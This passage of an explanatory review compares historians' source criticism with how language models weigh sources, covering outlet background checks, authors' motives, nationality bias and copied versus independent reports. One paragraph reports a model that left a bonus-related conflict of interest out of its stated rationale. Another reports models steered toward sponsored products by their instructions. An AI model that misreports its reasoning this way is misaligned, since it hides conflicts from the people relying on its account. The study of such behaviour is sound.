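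The five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval only 12% to 29% of the time. Pradhan and Goley found a possible reason in two of the open models by training simple classifiers, known as probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether statistics were valid or impossible. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the probes scored about 0.87 when the model read the claim alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when it read the whole conversation. The models may not check the statistics while combining sources, although a probe can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

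Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. Pradhan and Goley then gave them a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. With the checklist, the analyst's influence on Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible, but also from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley call this "blanket skepticism", which is too harsh a description of GPT-5.4. Its figure fell from 0.48 to 0.26 with impossible statistics and only from 0.58 to 0.54 with valid ones. The checklist increased the analyst's influence on two of the open models. Users would also rarely know in advance which errors to list.

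This makes the success of Zhang and colleagues' rule look less general. Their scenarios state each observer's record outright, so the model only has to take it into account. But a model has to work out that a confidence interval is impossible, and telling it to look for problems doesn't ensure that it will find the right ones.

### Telling a model about the outlet

Web documents don't come with their authors' track records. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposed having a model write a short background check on each outlet, covering its owners, funding, political leaning and history with fact-checkers. The idea comes partly from historians' source criticism. After retrieving a document from Syrian state news, one popular chatbot had denied that the Syrian government used chemical weapons. A note on who ran the outlet might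 have prevented this.

Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 human-written checks from the volunteer website Media Bias / Fact Check and tested how many of their facts models could reproduce. GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced 22.7% from memory and 26.1% with Google search. The most common omissions were the names of owners and editors. Some of the models' checks also contradicted the human-written ones. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote that the conspiracy website Natural News made its money mainly from selling health products, but the human-written check says the money came mainly from advertising.

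Readers judged that even these incomplete checks improved the answers. GPT-4 answered questions about controversial topics and known misinformation using one document at a time, with and without a generated check on the document's source. Eleven researchers in related fields compared the answers. They preferred the one written with a check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without in 26, and rated the answers with checks as much less misleading.

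These ratings measure preference, not accuracy, and GPT-4 was never given two documents to choose between. The checks also depend on sources that may be unreliable, as Schlichtkrull concedes in writing that "it's turtles all the way down". Historians have the same problem with a biographical dictionary, and solve it only by relying on works they already have reason to trust.

Later researchers have tried to gather better background information on outlets and use it where it helps. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a system that looks outlets up on Media Bias / Fact Check, fills gaps with generated background checks, and can turn a check into a credibility score used at different stages of retrieval and answering. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) present a public collection of web documents covering 200 outlets and report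 that models write better background checks with access to it.

Asking a model to assess its sources without giving it anything new seems to help less. In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b judged how trustworthy its documents were before rewriting its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Missing information, missing use or missing instruction

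A model's failure to favour the better source can have several causes, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

With real outlets, models go wrong partly because they lack information about which ones are reliable. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models' ratings of news sites agreed only moderately with experts' ratings. Accurate background checks could correct mistaken ratings, but an instruction to prefer reliable sites can't. The models in that study also followed their own ratings only moderately, so better ratings alone would not have been enough.

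Missing information can't explain the results on track records, because every model had the records in its input. The two older 27B Qwen models began to follow the records once the text restated them and added a rule, so a general inability to use records is not a good explanation for their results. They mostly lacked an instruction. Qwen3.5-9B must lack something else, because the rule changed how it treated copies but not how it treated records.

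Other models differ in the same way. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports how often four models adopted a wrong answer from a source that the text described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. When the stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, the adoption rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for a Gemma model and from 2.6% to 20.3% for a Claude model. A GPT model stayed below 10% throughout, and a Qwen model stayed between 25% and 29%. The GPT model may have ignored the source because it was sure enough of its own answers, whereas the Qwen model did follow the source but took little account of its stated accuracy.

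An instruction is also not always enough. The models in the SMeL Test were warned about bad sources and still repeated their claims. Some of the ability they lacked may have to come from training. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues used a method called Epistemic Context Learning to show that models can adjust their trust in others based on past interactions.

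People who use language models seem to expect such judgement without having to ask for it. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users, most of whom agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, and said that they would trust it less if it didn't. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-6 Sol always sided with the observer who had the better record, without a rule telling it to.

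## Allowing for an author's motives and bias

Even without knowing an author's track record, a historian can often work out what the author had to gain. Joseph Warren wanted British readers to side with the colonists, which weakens his account of Lexington but doesn't make it worthless, and in some cases a partisan may be the only witness.

Historians judge each of a partisan witness's statements separately. They ask whether the witness would have had reason to say the same thing if it were false. If so, the statement is weak evidence. A statement that harms the witness's own side, called an admission against interest, is usually much stronger, because people seldom invent facts that hurt them.

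### Two witnesses to a shooting

Suppose guards at a factory shot at a crowd of strikers, and the only evidence is two letters written the next day, one by the factory's manager and one by the union's secretary. Neither writer had seen the other's letter. Both write that the strikers threw stones. The manager adds that the guards shouted a warning before firing, and the secretary writes that they didn't.

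The strength of each statement depends on this ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(witness says it | it is true) / P(witness says it | it is false)

These probabilities are illustrative. If the strikers threw stones, the manager would mention it 90% of the time. If they didn't, he might still say they did 60% of the time, to excuse the guards. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. The secretary would prefer to leave the stones out, and so would mention them 30% of the time if the strikers threw them and invent them 1% of the time if they didn't. That ratio is 0.30 / 0.01 = 30.

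If the odds start even, the manager's statement alone makes the stones 60% likely. The same statement from the secretary alone makes them 97% likely, because it embarrasses the secretary.

Both witnesses say what suits them about the warning. If the manager would report a warning 90% of the time when there was one and 60% when there wasn't, his report again has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the secretary is equally partisan, the secretary's denial has a ratio of 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67 for a warning. The two ratios multiply to 1, so the odds of a warning don't change. A historian with these letters would accept the account of the stones and leave open whether there was a warning. Discarding both witnesses as biased would lose the evidence about the stones, and believing the more likeable one would settle the question of the warning without any evidence.

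Admissions can also mislead. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), a philosophical paper on how models should treat sources, argues that the extra weight an admission deserves depends on whether it is authentic and how much it harmed the speaker. If the company forged the secretary's letter, the admission has no value as evidence. Loi also notes, citing a guide to persuasion by Cialdini, that people concede small faults to seem honest. The secretary might mention the stones to make the denial of a warning more convincing.

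### When the text states the incentive

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether language models allow for a source's motives. It begins with the difference between what people say to influence others and what they reveal unintentionally, much like the difference between a speech and a private diary. Two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones were in an image. The second player then either received advice from the first or spied on the first player's real answer.

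Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their answers further towards another player's number when they had spied on it than when that player offered it as advice. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for it. Reasoning before answering made the models much easier to influence than people, who moved about a third of the way towards the other player's number.

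A second experiment varied who was speaking and what they stood to gain. A stranger, neighbour, friend or lover recommended a financial, property or medical option, in return for $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Wu and colleagues compared the language models' reactions with a formula from Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. It assumes that a speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards:

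joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for complete selfishness to 1 for complete altruism. Suppose a bad investment would cost the listener $500 and earn the speaker $100. If λ = 0.5, the joint reward for recommending it is −250 + 50 = −200, so recommending it is unattractive. If λ = 0.1, the joint reward is −50 + 90 = 40, so the speaker might well recommend it. Even a speaker with λ = 0.5 would be tempted if the payment were $1,000, because the joint reward would rise to −250 + 500 = 250.

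The listener judges a recommendation by how likely the speaker would be to make it if the investment were bad. A benevolent speaker with nothing to gain would rarely recommend a bad investment, so the recommendation is good evidence. A selfish speaker on a large commission would recommend good and bad investments alike, so the recommendation is little evidence of quality.

The researchers asked each language model, in separate conversations, how trustworthy the speakers were, how attractive the payments were, and how good the recommended option was. They put the first two sets of ratings into the formula and checked whether its predictions matched the third set. They also compared the models' answers with people's answers.

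| Language model | Correlation with the formula | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

The larger models allowed for motive much as people do. The models built to reason at length did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the formula was 0.793 when it decided for itself but −0.141 when it advised a user.

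The task was fairly easy because a model rated all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in one conversation and could see that only those two things changed. A historian with a single letter has no such comparison and usually has to work out what the author stood to gain.

### Real advertisements

Wu and colleagues then used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the product names removed. Three models rated the product, how much the deal benefited the channel, and the channel's trustworthiness. Their correlations with the formula were below 0.2 in every version.

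Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives usually helped. GPT-4o improved most, with its correlation rising from −0.006 to 0.312 when it answered on a user's behalf without reasoning first. Long advertisements remained harder. In another version with the added sentence, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.386 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and about zero for the longest quarter, which suggests that other details distracted it from the motive.

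These low correlations don't show that the models believed the advertisements. A model that rated every product poor, whatever the channel, would also have a correlation near zero. Every channel had a sponsor, so the incentives probably varied less than they did between $0 and $1,000, which makes a relationship harder to detect. Wu and colleagues add that the models may have considered the speakers' competence, which the formula leaves out.

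### Motives that the text leaves out

Sponsors on YouTube are visible, but the models in *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) didn't know their adviser's aims. The study tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, pick the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. The adviser, GPT-5, knew the right answer and was told either to help the model or to steer it away from the best choice.

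Without advice, the models succeeded in 67% to 74% of tasks on average. Harmful advice lowered success by about 41 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by about 20. There were only 24 tasks, so the figures for individual models are rough, but all six did much worse with the harmful adviser.

Robinson and colleagues also had the models estimate the value of following the advice, from −1 to 1. All six gave harmful advice a negative value on average and helpful advice a positive one. They could rate advice as bad and still follow it, just as other models identified a better source without using it. The researchers then built a system that uses these estimates to revise its assessment of the adviser and decide when to ignore it, much as a historian who catches a witness in one falsehood becomes warier of the rest of the testimony. This brought success back to about the level without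 advice and kept much of the benefit of good advice.

Models may also assume good motives too readily. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared people's ratings of motives with those of Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, and found the pattern its title describes.

Models may not treat even an obvious motive as a reason for caution. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) gave models business decisions that affected a manager's bonus. Some models mentioned the bonus but treated it as a business reason rather than a conflict of interest. In one trial, a model worked out that ending a research programme would save $75,000 and lift income above the target for the chief executive's bonus. It also reasoned that the bonus "should not be the primary driver". It left both points out of its final rationale, so a reader could not have allowed for the bonus.

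An assistant's instructions can bias its answers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested ten open-weight models with instructions that gently favoured a sponsored product, and they recommended it in 17% to 81% of trials. When the user asked for a comparison, the sponsored recommendation disappeared in 465 of 1,000 paired trials and appeared in only 6. Making the alternatives visible seems to have worked surprisingly well for such a short request.

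Disclosing sources' commercial ties would help users allow for bias themselves. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) proposes labelling answers that rely on sources with such ties, with a note that the ties don't mean the answer is wrong. Historians likewise treat an author's interest as a reason to look for other evidence, not as a refutation of the claim.

### Nationality and expected opinions

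A model may also discount a source that has nothing to gain. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), Germani and Spitale found that models agreed less with statements when they were attributed to Chinese people than when no author was named. In the preprint, the size of the drop depended heavily on the topic. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by about 6 percentage points overall but by 24 on international politics, where Grok 2's fell by 14 and o3-mini's by less than 3. Agreement did not visibly drop on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more when the author was Chinese.

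The models' explanations suggest that agreement fell when a statement didn't match the views expected of its author. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American.

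Germani and Spitale attribute the drop to the models assuming that people share their government's position and judging the statement from that position, not to hostility towards Chinese people. This is still unfair to the author, and it nearly reverses the rule on admissions. Someone from China who publicly supports Taiwan's independence may be taking a risk, which is a reason to think the person means it. That risk has little bearing on whether Taiwan should be independent, but it is no reason to reject the argument.

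A model could reasonably suspect that the label is false. Loi therefore treats as separate questions whether the named source really made the argument, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is. In several explanations Loi read, doubt about authorship had lowered the score for the argument itself.

Claude Sonnet 4 was inconsistent when authors appeared to argue against their usual politics. It lowered its rating of an argument for Germany's limit on public borrowing when the argument was attributed to Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, partly because the position didn't fit her party. In another conversation, it raised its rating of an argument for loosening the limit when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his apparent change of mind made the economic case more credible. The model treated Lindner's supposed change of mind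 much as a historian treats an admission, but it counted a similar surprise against the argument attributed to Esken.

These examples came from exploratory conversations in which earlier ratings could affect later ones. Loi then ran a preregistered study, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, using separate requests. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI policy at 0.36 out of 1 under the name of CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 under College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument at 0.74 under CODEPINK and 0.72 under College Republicans. A general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores by about the same amount, so the ratings must have depended on the combination of author and argument.

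### The model's own political slant

A model's own political slant can lower its trust in a partisan source, which can look like careful allowance for the source's bias. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, revised 2025), Yang and Menczer asked nine models to rate the credibility of 7,523 news sites from their web addresses alone. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with those of human experts.

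Yang and Menczer measured slant by subtracting the expert rating from the model's rating for each of 2,683 sites with a known partisan audience in the United States. If experts rate a left-leaning and a right-leaning site at 0.6 each, and a model rates them at 0.7 and 0.5, the differences are +0.1 and −0.1, which indicates a slant to the left. Comparing the raw ratings would be misleading because the experts also tended to rate the left-leaning sites higher.

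Seven of the nine models significantly favoured left-leaning sites by default. When prompted to identify as Republican, all nine favoured right-leaning sites. The average of a model's ratings as a Democrat and as a Republican was usually more accurate than either alone. Some errors were unrelated to politics, such as when five models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for that of an animal rights group with the same initials.

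The measure treats the experts as neutral, so any bias they have would distort it. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, also compared three models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets with public opinion. The models agreed more with the experts than with the public. Their ratings of American outlets were closest to centre-left opinion, while the German results were more mixed. One model sometimes named the rating organisations in its explanations, so it may agree with the experts partly because it learned their ratings.

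A political role can also change how a model reads individual statements. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), models playing people with invented biographies and values read the same posts under the names of three Spanish party leaders. Except on corruption, a rival's name lowered their support for a post, while the name of the leader closest to them made little or no difference. The study measured support for a message, which is a poor guide to whether a model would believe a rival's factual testimony.

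Even an unbiased rating of an outlet can't replace judgement about the claim. A poorly rated party newspaper is weak evidence for a scandal in the rival party, but could be good evidence for one in its own.

### Telling discounting from prejudice

A press release about Germani and Spitale's study on the news service idw advises users to ask a question with and without the source, and to suspect bias if the result changes. This is a useful warning sign, but a careful reader should also change an estimate on learning that the factory manager wrote the letter. A better test compares statements that help the author's side with statements that harm it. Relative to the same statement with no named author, the expected changes are:

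| Reader | Statement that helps the author's side | Statement that harms it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful historian | Less belief | More belief |
| Reader prejudiced against the author | Less belief | Less belief |
| Reader who expects people to support their own side | Little change | Less belief |
| Reader who ignores authors | No change | No change |

The test also needs claims in which the author has no stake. The manager's interest gives no reason to doubt his report that it was raining, so trusting that report less would suggest prejudice. Another check is to swap the two sides. If the manager and the secretary have the same stake and equally good records, but the model trusts the manager less on the warning and believes the secretary's denial, something other than their interests must be affecting its judgment. If a group does make more errors, the model may be justified in trusting its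 claims less in general, but only in proportion to the error rate.

Loi argues that an author's identity is useful for judging testimony that a reader can't check, but irrelevant to a proof that the reader can check. Models may be better than people at ignoring the source when only the logic matters. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels swayed people's judgements of logical fallacies more than models'.

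The Taiwan and healthcare examples are consistent with a reader who expects people to support their own side. Wu and colleagues' experiments are mostly relevant to the middle column, because every payment rewarded the speaker for making the recommendation. There is much less evidence on admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 gave Lindner extra credit in one conversation, but Loi's larger study had no version without a named author, so it can't show whether an unexpected source gains or loses credibility.

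## Telling independent confirmation from copies

The two letters about the factory shooting were useful partly because neither writer had seen the other's letter. If the secretary had copied the part about the stones from the manager, the historian would have had only the manager's word for it. Readers of the news often face this problem. When an agency reports that a minister will resign and three newspapers reprint the story, all three articles rely on one reporter's account.

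A newspaper that faithfully reprints a news agency's story will repeat a claim in it whether the claim is true or false. For a reader who already has the agency's story, the reprint therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. It adds evidence only if the newspaper checked the story.

### What three agreeing reports are worth

Related reports often fall somewhere between full independence and exact copying. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, work out how much such reports should count. In an imaginary case that illustrates their method, three clerks each took a note from the same parish register, now lost. All three notes give June, not July, as the month of a baptism. Nothing else favours either month, and each note has a 65% chance of being right.

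A note can be wrong because the register was wrong or because the clerk misread it. Let a be the probability that the register was right and e the probability that a clerk misread it. A note is right if neither mistake occurred, or if both did and cancelled out:

P(note is right) = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.65

Many combinations of a and e satisfy this. If the register was certainly right, each clerk must misread it 35% of the time, and the clerks' errors are independent even though they all used the same register. If the clerks never misread it, the register must be right 65% of the time, and the notes are pure copies. Shao and colleagues measure dependence by the correlation between two notes being right, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for pure copies.

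If the notes' errors are independent, each note favours June by a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.857. The combined ratio for three notes is 1.857³ = 6.41, so the probability of June is 6.41 / 7.41 = 0.865.

At a dependence of 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199. If the baptism was in June, all three notes will give June when the register was right and nobody misread it, or when the register was wrong and everybody did. The same reasoning applies to July:

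P(three notes give June | June) = 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

P(three notes give June | July) = 0.749 × 0.199³ + 0.251 × 0.801³ = 0.135

The ratio is 0.387 / 0.135 = 2.87, so the probability of June is 2.87 / 3.87 = 0.74. The three notes together provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent notes, since log 2.87 / log 1.857 ≈ 1.70.

| Dependence | Register right | Clerk misreads | Worth in independent notes | Probability of June |
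|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.000 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.702 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.274 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.000 | 0.65 |

Further notes from the same register soon stop helping. At a dependence of 0.3, the second note counts as 0.527 of an independent one, and the third as 0.176. However many clerks agreed, the probability that they were right could never exceed 0.749, because that is how often the register is right. Two notes with independent errors would give 0.775, so the historian should look for another record before seeking a fourth note from the same register.

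### How models treat reprints

Copying is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many matching articles.

They labelled 150 of the linked pairs with the help of an AI assistant. In 52 pairs both articles came from the same agency story, in 40 the outlets had the same owner, and in 22 the outlets had licensed the same material. Another 27 were false matches based on shared text such as login pages. Removing such text before the comparison eliminated most false matches in the labelled sample, but the overall share stayed at 18.9%.

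To find out whether models treat copies as confirmation, Metales and colleagues wrote claims about invented people and attributed them to invented outlets. Four models had to judge each claim true or false. These are the percentages of 80 false claims that they accepted:

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
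| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies, with a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates because they had no way to tell them apart. The useful comparison is therefore between rows. A model that counted copies as one report would accept about as many claims with three copies as with one.

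Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly didn't distinguish independent confirmation from copies. Only the number of outlets mattered to Llama's answers, and three copies from a single outlet had no more effect than one report. Repetition affected phi4's answers even within one outlet, and more outlets increased the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so the test could hardly show whether it counted copies.

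Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% was small enough to be chance, but having to choose between true and false had hidden much of the effect. When Metales and colleagues let the models answer "Unsure", Gemini Pro accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three copies. With the same option, phi4 was unsure about 68% of the claims after one report but only 4% after three copies.

Three differently worded versions of a story completely persuaded Gemini Pro. Varied wording is reasonably more convincing, since a historian would also treat identical wording as a sign of copying. But a copied story is easy to reword. When a note said the three versions were rewrites of one story, Gemini Pro's acceptance fell to 36%, while the other models still accepted most of the rewritten stories.

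Well-known names did not make copies more convincing. When identical reports carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini Pro. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rivals may itself look suspicious. Phi4 and Llama also accepted ten copies less often than three, which is harder to explain. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop in phi4, which accepted 93% of the claims when seven unrelated reports surrounded the three copies.

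### Repetition without a new source

Schuster and colleagues separated the effect of repeated text from the effect of an additional source. In their tests with fictional facts, 13 models favoured a government office over a social media user. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how much the models' preferences changed.

Showing the same user's table twice moved preferences by an average of 30.0 percentage points, enough for every model to favour the user over the government office. Attributing the second table to a different user moved them by 33.9 points. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government. Most of the effect therefore came from seeing the text twice, not from a second person agreeing.

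Schuster and colleagues compare this with the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a statement to be more accurate if they have encountered it before. The comparison is a useful description, but it doesn't explain how repetition affects a model.

Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, but on different tasks. Schuster and colleagues had models choose between two values, one of which appeared more often, and Llama favoured a repeated table from one user. Metales and colleagues asked whether a single claim was true, and Llama rejected every claim that came in three copies from one outlet. These results appear opposite, so a model's response to repetition in one kind of question is a poor guide to its response in another.

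Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources' credibility and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference.

### Telling a model that reports share a source

Metales and colleagues' experiment included a note stating that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The note made no significant difference to Llama or phi4, but Gemini Flash's acceptance fell to 79% with three copies and 20% with ten.

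With the note, Gemini Pro accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected all the true ones. This was an overreaction, because one wire story is still a report, and Gemini Pro had accepted 64% of the claims from a single report without a note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning against the story, not as information about how many reports there were. When it could answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is easier to defend.

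A table listing each report's original source, with no instruction, worked about as well as the note for Gemini Pro and better for Llama and Gemini Flash. A false note that the copies were independent had no significant effect on any model. Gemini Pro responded to notes that gave it a reason for doubt but not to one that gave it a reason for confidence. This protects against some false claims, but someone could use a false note about shared origin to discredit a true story.

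All four of these models date from 2024 or 2025. Shao and colleagues tested newer ones on a more exact task, in which two sources each gave three reports about whether something was in state 0 or state 1. The prompt included everything the models needed to calculate the right probability: the prior probability, the reliability of the reports, their dependence and which source each came from. The models answered 2,976 such problems with and without an instruction to use only each source's earliest report and count it once.

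Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly needed the instruction. Without it, their answers were within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 and 2,975 problems, respectively. They gave three agreeing reports a weight of about 1.70 when the dependence was 0.3 and 1.27 when it was 0.6, matching the correct values.

With the instruction, both followed the rule of counting each source once in every problem, and their answers became worse wherever the later reports carried separate information. Suppose the prior odds are even, the errors are independent, and all six reports give state 1. The exact odds are 1.857⁶ = 41 to 1, or a probability of 0.976. Counting each source once discards four useful reports and leaves odds of 1.857² = 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.775.

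Shao and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction as:

gain = average of (answer without rule − exact)² − average of (answer with rule − exact)²

A negative gain means the rule made the answers worse. For Opus and Sol, the gain was −0.044 when errors were independent and zero when the reports were pure copies. Because the reports are unreliable, even a perfect reasoner would make some error in predicting the state, and the loss of 0.044 is about a third of that reasoner's average squared error.

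Claude Haiku 5.5 had the opposite problem. Without the rule, it gave three agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. When the reports were pure copies, it gave them a weight of 2.9 instead of 1, almost as if they were independent. The rule improved its answers by 0.030 for pure copies but worsened them by 0.030 for independent reports.

GPT-6 Luna often just repeated the prior probability. The rule improved its answers by 0.014 when errors were independent, although Luna almost never gave the answer the rule required unless it matched the prior. A developer who checked only whether models followed the rule would rank Opus and Sol first and Luna last. Ranking them by how much the rule improved their answers when errors were independent would reverse that order.

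A different note worked better for the most accurate models. It said that copies and rewordings add nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that the model should avoid giving those reports too much or too little weight. This note worsened none of the four models' average results by more than 0.0002, but it helped Haiku much less with pure copies than the strict rule did.

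These problems tested probability more than source criticism, because the prompt contained every relevant figure. In an exploratory version, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact dependence with one of four verbal levels and left out the other details of how errors arose. Opus and Sol could no longer give exact answers, but they still gave agreeing reports less weight when dependence was higher. Opus valued three agreeing reports at 1.86 when the exact figure was 1.70, a small error given that it had only a verbal description.

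### Discounting every further report

A model can give a second report less weight without considering where it came from. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, explain how this could happen. They compared models' answers before and after a message proposed an answer, in more than ten million trials with 12 open-weight models. Their formula for the effect is:

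new odds = (old odds)^w × strength of the message

The old odds are the model's odds for the proposed answer before the message. The exponent w is how much weight the model gives its earlier belief. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, w is 1. In the nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested most thoroughly on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so a new message partly replaced the earlier belief.

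Suppose the odds start even, w is 0.4, and two messages support the same answer, each with a strength of 10. After the first message, the odds are 10 to 1. After the second, they are 10^0.4 × 10, or about 25 to 1. An ideal reasoner would reach 100 to 1 if the messages were independent and stay at 10 to 1 if the second was a copy. The formula gives 25 to 1 in both cases because it has no term for whether one message was copied from another, so this model would give copies too much weight and independent reports too little.

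Kawada and Kellis report that a second message added less than the first, as the formula predicts. To show that models recognise copies, a researcher also has to compare a copied report with an independent one, as Zhang and colleagues did with their messengers.

The formula also predicts that later messages have more influence, because each new message shrinks the effect of those before it. That would be a poor way to combine historical documents, because their order in the prompt is usually unrelated to their value.

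Documents can also share errors with the model's memory. Kawada and Kellis found that models accepted their own most common wrong answer to a sum more readily than other wrong answers. Gemma 4 31B accepted it 65% of the time, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers it hadn't produced. Some difference is reasonable, because a claim that already seems likely needs less support. But the model's belief may not be independent of the document. For example, if a model had learned the wrong year for the Casio watch from Wikipedia, the BBC article would seem to confirm it.

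### Removing copies and training against repetition

If a model can't discount copies, the system around it can remove them first. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that learns from a stream of news and has a model judge each claim. When they showed the models only one report from each detected group of copies, all four accepted fewer copied falsehoods, with reductions ranging from 10 percentage points for Gemini Flash to 24 for phi4. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by at most 4.2 points.

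The remaining errors came partly from missed copies. The detector in this simulation recognised a lightly edited reprint 92% of the time. If a false story has ten reprints, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57, and a single missed reprint looks like a second source. A false story with more reprints is therefore more likely to appear independently confirmed.

The detector compared sequences of five words, so rewording defeated it completely. Three language models each rewrote 200 articles, and it recognised none of the 600 rewrites. Metales and colleagues then tried comparing the names, dates, figures and quotations in the articles:

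novelty = items found only in the later article / all items in the later article

If a later article contains ten such items and three are new, its novelty is 0.3. The test treats any article scoring below 0.4 as a copy. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports about the same event.

They used both detectors on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted invented claims. The effect on phi4 was large:

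| How the false claim spread | Accepted with all reports | Accepted with copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Reworded copies | 67% | 14% |
| Reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two sources that coordinated without copying | 62% | 61% |

The result for reprints is too favourable, because Metales and colleagues had used the same word-matching method to find those reprints. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem. Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points, and the share that Llama 3.2 accepted by about 10 points. Llama had evidently accepted many true claims only because they were repeated.

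Simply counting reports would have been worse. In the simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with at least three reports let in every copied falsehood but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true claims had fewer than three reports.

Schuster and colleagues changed the model instead of the evidence. They trained a version of Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Training reduced this quantity:

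loss = 0.2 × KL(T(U) ‖ S(U)) + 0.8 × KL(T(U) ‖ S(R))

T is the original model, and S is the model being trained. U is a prompt that includes each table once, and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. KL measures how far the second set of answer probabilities departs from the first. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences between sources, and the second penalises changes caused by repetition.

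Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source contradicted a repeated claim that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The result also held for types of source absent from training.

However, the training doesn't teach a model which sources are independent. After training, the model treated two users who each had their own table more like two users who shared one. This is right if one user copied the other, but a second user who checked the fact separately should count for more.

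### Grading the chain of transmission

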